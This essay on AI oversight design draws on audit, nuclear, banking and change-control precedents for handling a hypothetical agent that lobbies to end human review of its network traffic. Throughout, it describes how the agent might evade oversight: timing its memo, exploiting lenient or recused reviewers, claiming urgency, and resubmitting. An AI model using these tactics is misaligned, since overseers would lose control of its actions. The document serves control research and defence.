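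The European Union goes further and requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the audit firm itself, generally after ten years, though member states can allow longer. An earlier version of the American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that changes of firm were more disruptive than mandatory changes of partner. But American companies choose when to change firms, and may do so because something has gone wrong, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of changes scheduled years in advance.

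*Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations* linked an audit partner's departure before the five-year limit to serious problems, such as accounts that the company later had to restate. There was no link when the partner left for an ordinary reason such as retirement. A laboratory that moves a reviewer early without such a reason should therefore have someone recheck that reviewer's recent approvals.

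### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants and has repeatedly changed the limit on how long they may stay. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts that the limit started at three years and rose to five in 1981. Two years later GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, objected that inspectors needed one to two years to learn a plant and that forced moves would drive experienced people out. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 and restored the five-year limit in 1988. It later moved to seven years, and in September 2025 it approved ten because it was still having trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

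By GAO's figures, an inspector limited to three years at a plant spends between a third and two-thirds of that time learning the plant, compared with between a tenth and a fifth under a ten-year limit.

Callan thought the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but he gave no measurements. The longer limits don't show that long stays are safe either, since the NRC adopted the latest one to fill vacancies. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explained that inspectors live near their plants and so had to move at least every seven years. A laboratory's reviewers could change jobs without moving house, so it could set much shorter terms.

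The NRC also uses cheaper measures. According to its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Their managers watch them at work every year where practicable and record how objective they are, meaning how free of both favouritism and hostility towards the plant. Inspectors must also disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees (*Resident Inspector Program*, NRC, 2022).

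### Bank examiners

Bank regulators worry about capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the organisations they oversee. Two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, require their staff in key roles supervising large banks to rotate every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates the examiners who lead its inspections, but not the case managers who review their reports and deal with the bank.

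GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), which followed the failure of two large banks, recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers of large banks. Examiners of two banks had described case managers who seemed biased, including some who held possibly inappropriate informal meetings with a bank. The FDIC objected that case managers are themselves a defence against capture, work from regional offices and visit banks only occasionally. GAO heard from only a small, unrepresentative group of examiners, so it couldn't show how common the bias was or whether rotation would have prevented it.

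There is better evidence that the choice of examiner matters. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that some examiners are persistently stricter than others, and that banks tend to take more risks after an unexpectedly lenient rating. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) reports that federal supervisors downgrade banks about twice as often as state supervisors do. Neither result shows that examiners soften as they get to know a bank. But scheduled changes let researchers compare different overseers of the same bank, and a laboratory could likewise compare different reviewers of the same agent.

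Replacing too many overseers at once can leave inexperienced people in the role. *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 35 per cent of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with previous years. Alix attributes this to job cuts and turnover, not to rotation, but a badly planned rotation could have the same result.

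### A term limit for network reviewers

The laboratory might give each network reviewer a twelve-month term. If learning the agent's normal traffic takes three months, the reviewer would work at full skill for three-quarters of the term, compared with half of a six-month term. The laboratory should stagger the terms so that its reviewers are never all new. Each new reviewer could overlap with the departing one, as NRC inspectors do for about three months, but should judge a sample of the logs before hearing whether the departing reviewer trusts the agent.

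Reviewers also need time away from the model itself. A reviewer whose next job involves programming with the same model all day may return to the network review even more attached to the model.

Rotation can also help the agent, because the agent will eventually face the most lenient reviewer. Suppose the laboratory has four reviewers, and the agent makes one wrong proposal in each of four terms. One reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of approving a wrong proposal, and the other three have a 2 per cent chance each. If the laboratory picks one reviewer at random to stay for all four terms, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 25 per cent. If each reviewer serves one term, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.98³, or about 34 per cent. Rotation would still be better if strict reviewers became lenient enough when they stayed for several terms. The laboratory can reduce the risk by using planted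 requests to identify the lenient reviewer, and by requiring each new reviewer to uphold earlier refusals unless there is new evidence.

### Deciding who steps aside

The laboratory should base recusal decisions as far as possible on facts that someone else can check. The table shows how it might treat a reviewer who is due to decide whether to end the network review.

| The reviewer's situation | Step aside? | Reason |
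|---|---|---|
| Helped to write the proposal | Yes | Would be judging their own work |
| Has a bonus that depends on the agent's output | Yes | Gains from a faster agent |
| Uses the same model as a companion | Yes | May want to please or protect it |
| Has campaigned publicly for or against the agent | Yes | Would find it hard to change sides |
| Has refused the agent's last nine proposals | No | May simply have been right |
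| Finds the memo convincing | No | Overseers may have opinions, and the evidence rules still apply |

If past refusals were grounds for recusal, an agent could remove a strict reviewer by accurately reporting how often that reviewer had turned it down. A manager in the research group might use the same tactic to remove a skeptical reviewer. Someone outside the group should therefore decide on recusals, preferably before the reviewer reads the memo, and should pick the replacement at random from trained staff.

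Recusal should apply only to decisions to loosen a control, so a recused reviewer could still block the agent's traffic on seeing a leak. If the laboratory lets any one person tighten a control, a reviewer attached to the agent can't stop a colleague from doing so.

### What attached staff may know

A reviewer who is fond of the agent may also be right about it. About 6 per cent of the posts studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* expressed both personal attachment to GPT-4o and dependence on it for work. Some users had built their working methods around the model, so losing it disrupted their work regardless of their affection for it.

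The reviewer might also know something about the agent's welfare. The agent's messages might, for example, repeatedly describe distress when the review delays its requests. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer. The messages might only imitate human writing, or the agent might have learned that they get controls removed. But they might also be a sign of something that matters, and the person who reads the logs every day may be the only one to notice. If noticing such things makes people attached, silencing attached reviewers would also silence most of the people who noticed.

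A recused reviewer should therefore lose the vote but still be able to give evidence. The reviewer could submit a written account with the relevant logs, declare the attachment, answer questions and leave before the others decide. A colleague with no attachment could then draw a fresh sample of logs to check whether the pattern is real. If it is, the laboratory may be able to respond without ending the review, perhaps by speeding it up or giving the agent different tasks.

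This only partly answers the objection. Evidence carries less weight than a vote, and the remaining overseers might dismiss any talk of AI welfare. The NRC's definition of objectivity would justify recusing someone hostile to the agent, but not someone who finds the topic silly. The laboratory could reduce this problem by including a person who studies AI welfare and has never worked with the agent.

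### Attachments people hide

Reviewers may hide an attachment to the agent because they fear ridicule or expect to lose their jobs. GAO promised anonymity to the bank examiners it interviewed, partly because some feared retaliation, even though they were discussing how their agency worked rather than their own feelings. If four of 20 reviewers are attached to the agent but only one admits it, recusal leaves the other three in place.

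More people might answer honestly if the laboratory asked everyone the same questions about what they do, such as whether they have used the model for personal conversations in the past month. The answers should go to someone outside their chain of management and have no effect on pay. Reviewers should also be able to step aside without giving a reason. To protect their privacy, the laboratory could excuse four of its 20 reviewers at random from each decision. If a fifth privately asked to be left out, colleagues would see five people missing but not know which one had asked. This would leave fewer reviewers for each decision.

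Rotation works better than monitoring staff chats for an attachment that nobody admits, because the reviewer will leave at the end of the term anyway. Phang and colleagues' classifiers detected emotional conversations without any person reading them, and a laboratory could run similar software on its staff's chats, but reviewers who knew about this would probably move their private conversations to a personal account. If a reviewer admits an attachment late, the laboratory should not punish the delay, but someone else should recheck what that reviewer approved.

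## Mandatory delays

Even a new reviewer with no attachment to the agent can find its memo convincing on their first day. A mandatory delay sets a minimum time between proposing a change and making it, regardless of how many people agree. In the network review, the laboratory might require the review to continue for at least two weeks after the memo.

A delay gives the overseers' enthusiasm time to fade, colleagues who weren't consulted a chance to object, and someone time to check the agent's claims independently. It also reduces the agent's control over when the overseers decide, so the agent gains less by sending its memo just before a deadline or while the strictest reviewer is on holiday.

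Even if the overseers do nothing during the two-week delay, enthusiasm for the proposal can fade and the agent can lose control over when the decision is made. Objections and checks, however, require people to use that time to announce the proposal, read it and examine the logs.

A fixed delay still gives the agent some control over when a decision is made. If every decision falls exactly 14 days after the memo, an agent that wants a decision during a holiday week can send the memo two weeks earlier. The laboratory could prevent this by deciding all proposals to loosen controls at a monthly meeting, held on a date when the usual reviewers are present.

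### How long AI persuasion lasts

Experiments have given different results on how quickly people return to their earlier views after an AI system has persuaded them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than it did among people who had discussed something neutral. Ten days and two months later, the researchers found no significant change from the level straight after the conversation.

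*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026 and still report that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

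Political persuasion seems to fade faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on another experiment, reports that about a third of the effect on support for election candidates lasted a month. In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after a median of ten months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating to charity, about four and a half months after the original conversation.

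Other results on how long a chatbot's persuasion lasts are mixed. In a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people whom a chatbot had persuaded to judge behaviour more strictly were just as strict two weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a shift towards following moral rules partly faded over two weeks, while a shift towards judging actions by their consequences did not fade significantly. Sheen (2025) tested a chatbot's arguments about free trade and legal markets in kidneys. Most of the effects lasted a week, but after seven weeks only the arguments told as stories still had an effect.

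It is unclear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted so well. The AI system answered each person's own reasons with evidence on a factual question, whereas political opinions also depend on values, and people keep hearing the other side. If that explains it, the effect of a factual memo written for particular overseers might also fade slowly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which conversations with an AI system made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but never more confident. An agent that wants a control removed may only need to make the overseers doubt the control.

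### Support after a month

Suppose reading the memo raises the share of a laboratory's overseers who want to end the network review from 30 to 70 per cent. If 40 per cent of that 40-point gain lasts a month, support falls to 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 per cent, and a majority vote to end the review fails. If 80 per cent of the gain lasts, support is 62 per cent, and the vote passes. In this example, waiting a month changes the result only if at least half of the gain disappears.

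The table applies the measured rates to the same example. It is only a rough guide, because the experiments measured average changes in attitude, not how many people changed sides.

| Subject of the persuasion | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining | Support in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all | About 70% |
| British political issues, 2025 experiments | 1 month | 36–42% | 44–47% |
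| Election candidates | 1 month | About a third | 43% |
| British policy questions, 2026 experiments | 10 months (median) | 14% | 36% |

A shorter wait would have less effect. If 40 per cent of the gain remains after a month and it shrinks by the same proportion each day, about 63 per cent remains after two weeks, since √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Support would then be 55 per cent, and the overseers would vote to end the review. They would have to wait about 23 days for support to fall to 50 per cent.

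Even that may be optimistic, because an overseer can reread the memo on the morning of the vote and the agent can send another. The laboratory could stop the agent from adding new arguments during the wait but still let reviewers ask it questions.

A more serious problem is that support for a good proposal can fade as quickly as support for a bad one. If both fall to 46 per cent, the laboratory refuses both and has learned nothing during the month about which was right. With the figures used earlier, a proposal with a 50 per cent chance of being right has the same chance after two weeks of waiting. If the laboratory uses those weeks to run the planted-request test and the proposal passes, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

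Waiting alone may therefore be enough if the overseers were angry or in a hurry, but it is not enough if the memo's reasons will look just as good next month or if the laboratory also wants to approve correct proposals.

### Gun purchases and doorstep sales

Some of the best evidence that a delay can prevent harm comes from American laws that make gun buyers wait, usually for a few days, before they collect their gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, used changes in state laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent.

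Later estimates are smaller. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) found in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* that delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 per cent, without a significant rise in other suicides, and had no significant effect on homicides. But Christoph Koenig and David Schindler found lower homicide rates in states with delays when demand for guns surged across the country in late 2012. The evidence on suicide is more consistent, which makes sense if many suicidal crises pass quickly.

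An overseer who has calmly accepted a memo is not in a crisis, so the gun studies provide little evidence about whether a delay would change that overseer's mind. They are more relevant to a decision made in anger, such as ending the review an hour after it has ruined someone's experiment. Some waiting-period laws also give the authorities time to check the buyer's background, so the benefit may not come only from people calming down.

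Consumer law gives people a similar chance to reconsider. In the European Union, shoppers can generally cancel an online or doorstep purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and an American federal rule allows three business days for many doorstep sales. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers, they reported that customers rarely cancelled under the American rule. Perhaps few customers regretted buying, or the rule had discouraged the worst sales tactics. But some people probably forgot, or didn't want to admit a mistake. Online shoppers do often return clothes, but by then they have learned something new by trying them on.

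The laboratory should keep the review running for two weeks and then require a new vote to end it, so that the review continues if nobody votes. This resembles the waiting period for a gun purchase, in which the buyer doesn't receive the gun until the wait is over. If the laboratory instead ended the review today and gave overseers two weeks to change their minds, as with a doorstep sale that stands unless the customer cancels it, the agent would be unwatched in the meantime and the laboratory would be relying on the overseers to reverse their own decision.

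### Time locks

A laboratory can enforce the delay with a time lock, a program that applies a change only after a set period. Time locks are common in blockchain finance, where public programs hold people's money and users who own voting tokens can approve changes to those programs.

The lending service Compound uses a time lock to delay changes. Once voters approve a change, its exact instructions go into a public queue with the earliest time they can run. Anyone can read them, and users who object can withdraw their money before the change takes effect. Compound's original time lock required a wait of at least two days, and a change expired if nobody applied it within 14 days after it became eligible. Any change to the length of the delay also had to go through the time lock.

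If abolishing a two-week wait itself took two weeks, an agent would gain no time by persuading the head of research to waive the wait for the network review. The laboratory would also have to prevent anyone from bypassing the program, for example by changing the computer's clock or editing the review software directly.

A public queue is useful only if someone reads it. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk, another blockchain finance project, that would transfer its funds to the attacker. The proposal was public for about a day before the attacker borrowed enough voting power to pass it and took the money. The laboratory should therefore name two people to read each queued change and write down what the change would do. If either fails to report, the change should stay in the queue.

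Delays can also block urgent repairs. In 2021, a faulty update caused Compound to pay some users far too much of its own token. The developers could not quickly stop the payments because any correction needed about a week of voting and waiting.

### Tightening at once, loosening later

Compound's problem suggests a rule under which controls can be tightened at once but loosened only after a delay. The reason is the same as for letting one person tighten a control but not loosen it. An engineer could block a leaking agent's traffic immediately, but ending the network review would take two weeks.

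As stated, though, the rule makes a mistaken tightening slow to undo. Suppose an engineer blocks all the agent's traffic because of a false alarm. Unblocking it is a loosening, so the agent would be idle for two weeks, and the engineer might hesitate to block traffic next time. The laboratory can avoid this by letting staff return to the previous setting without a delay once a second person has confirmed that the alarm was false. The two-week wait would then apply only to settings looser than the one before the alarm.

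Some changes tighten one safeguard and loosen another. The agent might propose a strict automatic filter for requests to unfamiliar machines in return for ending human review of requests to familiar ones. If the laboratory treated this as a tightening because the filter is strict, human review would end without any wait. The laboratory should split the proposal if possible, adding the filter today and ending human review only after the mandatory delay. If the parts can't be separated, the whole proposal should wait.

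### When a loosening is urgent

The asymmetric rule can do harm when loosening a control would prevent damage. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the laboratory's servers, at a loss of 1 unit a day, and the agent proposes skipping the network review to download repairs quickly. A two-week wait loses 14 units if the agent is right, and skipping the review loses 10 if it is wrong. Approving at once is therefore better on average if the chance that the agent is right is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. The rule would wrongly delay a proposal with a 50 per cent chance of being right.

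Often the laboratory can remove the urgency without loosening any controls. It could disconnect the affected servers, which tightens controls and can happen immediately. An engineer could download the repairs by hand, or the reviewers could handle those requests first. If these steps cut the loss to 0.1 units a day, waiting would lose only 1.4 units, and the agent would need about an 88 per cent chance of being right to justify skipping the review.

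The laboratory could also complete the waiting period before an emergency happens. After the usual two weeks, it might approve automatic downloads from three named software suppliers, so the agent could get most repairs without a new decision.

In some emergencies, every alternative is still too slow or does harm itself, for example because a hospital depends on the servers. The laboratory needs an emergency exception for those cases. The exception needs its own limits, because an agent that wanted to skip the wait would call every proposal urgent if that were enough.

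### Repeated proposals

A mandatory delay takes up the overseers' time but barely hinders a patient agent. Suppose each wrong proposal has an independent 5 per cent chance of approval and the agent submits a new one as soon as the last is refused. With a two-week wait, the agent gets 26 decisions a year, and the chance that at least one wrong proposal is approved is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74 per cent. If the agent can have several proposals waiting at once, the delay doesn't limit the number of attempts.

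Repetition may also make each attempt more likely to succeed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people recovered less from a model's manipulative messages after seeing them repeatedly. That study concerned tactics such as appeals to authority and false urgency, so repeated honest memos might affect people differently.

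Once an agent has persuaded an overseer about one control, the overseer might also be slightly readier to doubt the next. New Atlas, in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes two experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about recent acts of political violence. In the first, people who had talked to the chatbot about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump had about half the odds, two months later, of believing that officials would hide the truth about a second attempt. The follow-up to the other experiment, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, was less conclusive. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that any carry-over to other beliefs after about a month was only around one point.

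The laboratory can make repetition less useful by doubling the wait after each refusal. The agent would get decisions after 2, 6, 14 and 30 weeks, and a fifth after more than a year. With four decisions, the chance of a wrongful approval within the year falls to about 19 per cent. For this to work, the laboratory would have to count a reworded memo, or the same idea from a researcher, as the same proposal.

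Doubling the wait after each refusal also delays an agent that was right the first time. If the overseers mistakenly refuse its proposal, they won't reconsider it for four weeks, and if they refuse it again, for another eight. New evidence should therefore reset the wait to two weeks if it is a test result or a newly discovered fault that someone other than the agent has confirmed. This would limit the delay for an honest agent with a real discovery without shortening it for one that had only rewritten its memo.

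## Change control for safety-critical systems

A waiting period is most useful if somebody examines the proposal during that time. Change control is a formal process for proposing, assessing, approving, recording and reversing changes to a system. It specifies who examines a proposal, in what order, and what they must write down. In the United States, nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical device makers must all follow some version of it, because a badly judged change in any of them can kill people.

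### Eight steps for the network review

A laboratory could handle the proposal to end its network review as follows.

1. Fix a baseline. Before anyone proposes a change, the laboratory records what the control is (staff review every request to an outside machine), why it exists, and how the laboratory measures whether it works.
2. Write a request. The agent, or an engineer who agrees with it, states the exact change and the reasons for it. The agent's memo belongs here.
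3. Screen the request. An engineer compares the proposed settings with the baseline and answers a few fixed questions, such as whether any request could now leave without review. If so, the proposal must go through all the remaining steps. A new font on the reviewers' screens would not need to.
4. Assess the impact. Someone who did not propose the change estimates how many bad requests would get out and how much damage one could do.
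5. Approve a trial. The approver must be someone other than the requester, as separation of duties requires.
6. Test. The laboratory runs the planted-request test, and the change goes ahead only if the reviewers catch as many as the baseline demands.
7. Record the decision. The laboratory keeps the request, the assessment, the test results and the approver's reasons.
8. Prepare to reverse it. Before the review ends, engineers demonstrate that they can restart it within an hour, and the laboratory names the people who may order them to.

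The memo has the most influence at the second step, because the people who assess the impact and approve the trial have to use their judgement, and a memo can sway them. As with an independent double-check, the assessor should study the logs before reading it. Screening depends on what the new settings would do, and they would let requests leave without review even if the memo is accurate about delays to safety research. The planted-request test doesn't depend on the memo either.

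An agent could also try to avoid the later steps by describing the change as routine maintenance. The screening engineer should therefore check the settings themselves rather than the agent's description of them.

Restarting the review can't undo a leak, so a safer trial would end the review only on a copy of the network that holds no real secrets.

### What a nuclear plant may change alone

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out a detailed screening rule for changes at American nuclear plants. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and gives the calculations showing that they will work. A plant may change what the report describes without asking the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence and meets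 none of eight criteria. If the change meets any of the criteria, the plant must first obtain a licence amendment.

The table groups the eight criteria and gives a comparable question for the network review.

| The plant must ask first if the change would | Comparable question for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident or malfunction more than minimally more likely | Will more bad requests get out? |
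| Make a known accident or malfunction more than minimally more harmful | Could one bad request carry more sensitive data? |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Could the agent reach machines it can't reach now? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Would the cap on outgoing data rise? |
| Depart from the method used to show that the plant is safe | Does the proposal judge the review by a different measure? |

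The last criterion would apply to the agent's memo, where the agent judges the review by its own record of 10,000 clean requests, while the laboratory's baseline uses the number of planted requests that reviewers catch. A nuclear plant may alter part of its existing method on its own only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. These limits prevent someone from getting the answer they want just by choosing a more favourable way to calculate.

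The criteria are mostly one-sided. A plant operator usually doesn't need permission for a change that makes an accident less likely, but does for one that makes an accident noticeably more likely. This resembles the rule that an engineer acting alone may tighten a control but not loosen it.

The NRC does not see each decision as the plant makes it. The plant has to write down why a change meets none of the criteria and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must keep records of facility changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. Plant staff who had accepted a bad argument could therefore write a sincere but mistaken evaluation and go ahead with the change, and the NRC might not find the mistake for two years. The network could leak data on its first day without reviewers, so someone outside the research group should do the screening for the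 network review.

Another difficulty is that the regulation puts no number on "minimal". Before the NRC revised the rule in the Federal Register (1999), a plant had to ask the NRC for approval whenever a change might increase the risk of a known accident at all. The newer test saves a lot of paperwork on trivial changes. But the baseline includes changes the plant has already made, so small increases could add up. If 20 changes each made an accident 5 per cent more likely, the accident would end up about 2.7 times as likely as at the start (1.05^20 ≈ 2.65). The limits on the barriers prevent some of this drift, and the NRC can look for the rest in the plant's reports. A laboratory could prevent it more simply by comparing every proposal with both the original review and the current one.

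It is hard to measure how many accidents the rule has prevented, because it covers every holder of an American operating licence, leaving no similar plants without the rule for comparison. A laboratory can use the rule mainly as an example of how to write the screening questions before a proposal arrives.

### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

Chemical plants call the same process management of change. People usually argue for it by citing the 1974 explosion at the Nypro works in Flixborough, England, a plant that made an ingredient of nylon. The explosion killed 28 workers and injured 36 more. According to the British safety regulator HSE's summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, the toll would have been higher on a weekday, when people would have been in the main office block.

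The Flixborough works heated a flammable liquid, cyclohexane, in six reactors connected in a row. In late March, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor and removed it. To keep producing, they joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe had bends. The openings at each end were 28 inches wide, but the widest pipe on site was 20 inches. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Flixborough Case History* (2005), which summarises the official inquiry, reports that the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Staff checked that a 20-inch pipe could withstand the normal pressure, but not what that pressure would do to a pipe with bends. After about eight weeks, the pipe burst and released an estimated 30 tonnes of vapour, which exploded.

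A minister told Parliament that the inquiry had found nothing unacceptably risky in the plant's original design (Hansard, 1975). Nobody at Nypro had realised that the bypass raised an engineering problem. The post of works engineer was vacant, and none of the senior staff could recognise what the minister called a simple problem. The HSE's summary suggests that a fire on a smaller pipe may have burst the bypass, though the inquiry rejected that explanation. In either case, the staff had failed to assess the bypass properly.

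No one at Flixborough opposed the bypass. The investigators thought the urgency to restart production had distracted people from examining their own plan. An overseer who reads that the network review is delaying safety research is under similar pressure, and may approve a change without noticing that it raises a hard question. A mandatory step requiring people to consider that question would help in both situations.

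*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires American employers to consider the technical basis for a change to a process before making it, along with its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before restarting the process. If the change is significant enough to alter the recorded safety information, they must carry out a separate review before start-up to confirm that the equipment matches its design and that these steps are complete.

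The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is a part that meets the existing design specification. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one needs no review, but replacing a reactor with a 20-inch pipe would. The exemption keeps routine repairs quick, but it is an obvious loophole for anyone who can describe a new part as equivalent to the old one. If the agent proposed replacing human reviewers with an automatic filter that "performs the same function", the laboratory should treat the filter as a change that needs review.

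Unlike the nuclear rule, the chemical rule never requires a regulator to approve a proposed change. The employer decides who authorises it, so a company whose managers have all accepted the same bad argument can complete every step and still make the change.

A form might not have prevented the Flixborough disaster either. With no mechanical engineer on site, the person assessing the bypass might have signed without seeing the danger. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Richard Mundy describes an earlier change whose danger would have been even harder to spot. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. Mundy thinks a formal review might have missed this, and recommends including people from several disciplines. For the network review, that might mean an engineer who understands the traffic and a security specialist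 who knows how attackers hide data in it.

Staffing changes can also weaken a control. According to Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, the American workplace safety agency issued a memorandum in 2009 on when staffing and other organisational changes need the same analysis. If the laboratory cut its network reviewers from six to two, every setting would stay the same, but each reviewer would have three times as many requests to read. An agent might find it easier to argue for this cut than for ending the review, so the baseline should include the number of reviewers.

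Temporary changes need the same scrutiny as permanent ones. AIChE's *Manage Temporary Changes* (2012) describes a plant where staff in a hurry connected a pressure sensor with tubing that did not follow the design codes. They skipped the review because the arrangement was temporary. The tubing was still there about three years later, when it ruptured and started a fire that destroyed the plant.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

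Reviewing every change in full would be very slow for software that makers retrain often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application. Congress added these plans to the U.S. Code in December 2022.

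The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the specific changes, the method for developing and testing them (including the results a change must achieve), and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Plans can cover devices that update themselves automatically. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) explains that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. According to Healthcare Dive, a change must also stay within the device's intended use.

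Suppose a maker retrains a program that looks for skin cancer, and the new version falls just short of the accuracy in the plan. Even if the maker has a good argument that the shortfall doesn't matter, it can't release the new version on that basis alone. It will probably need a new application, and if it goes ahead without following the plan, the FDA can seek a court order or seize the devices. A maker that considers its departure from the plan insignificant can discuss it with the FDA, but must then convince an agency that doesn't profit from the device.

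A laboratory could write a similar plan for the network review. The plan might let reviewers check only a random half of the requests to ten named machines once they have caught at least 95 of 100 planted requests in each of three consecutive months. Suppose those machines receive 400 of the agent's 1,000 daily requests. If three requests in every 10,000 were bad, one would go out unchecked about every 17 days, compared with about every three days if the laboratory ended the review. Overseers could decide in advance whether they can accept that rate. An honest agent would get faster service as soon as the results came in, without having to persuade anybody.

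The law requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a poor device approved by promising later improvements. The law also limits drift. A maker that wants clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, not with one that has since changed under a plan.

Advance approval gives an agent more to gain by influencing the plan while it is being written. An agent that persuaded the laboratory to accept 70 catches out of 100 instead of 95 would get every loosening the plan allowed, without anyone examining each one separately. Overseers should therefore write the plan without the agent's help, or at least examine its suggestions as strictly as they would a proposal to end the review.

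### Evidence that approval boards don't help

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations build software. Many companies have a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that must approve changes before they reach customers. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports 2019 research in which approval by such boards or by senior managers was associated with slower delivery. The researchers found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by three of the programme's researchers, calls approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

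Slow approval could also do harm, according to DORA, because teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and harder to check. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes as they write them, and that automated tests catch mistakes early. Peer review still keeps authors from approving their own work.

Boards can also become a formality. *Implementing technology change*, by the British regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyses more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that the firms' boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes, and that some boards had not rejected any. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

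A careful board can have a high approval rate. If teams submit only proposals they expect to pass, and 95 per cent of those are sound, a perfect board would approve 95 per cent. A laboratory could test its board by submitting deliberately flawed proposals, as it can test its overseers.

DORA's findings come from surveys, so they show which practices and results occur together but not whether one causes the other. Companies with fragile systems or a history of failures may be more likely to set up a board. If the board then reduced their failures to the same level as other companies', the data would show no difference.

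The way failure is measured is a bigger problem for applying the findings to AI oversight. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists the programme's four original measures as how often teams release changes, how long a change takes, how long recovery takes, and what share of changes fail. The last counts a ten-minute web page outage and a leak of every customer's data as one failure each. The difference matters because changes can cause a disproportionate share of severe failures. In the FCA's data, they caused 7.4 per cent of all incidents that affected customers but 24 per cent of the severe ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

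Suppose 10 per cent of changes cause ordinary failures and one change in 10,000 causes a disaster. A board that prevented half the disasters but no ordinary failures would lower the overall failure rate from 10.01 to 10.005 per cent, which no survey would detect. Even researchers who counted only disasters would need about 470,000 changes with a board and as many without one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. DORA's result is therefore compatible with boards preventing many disasters or none.

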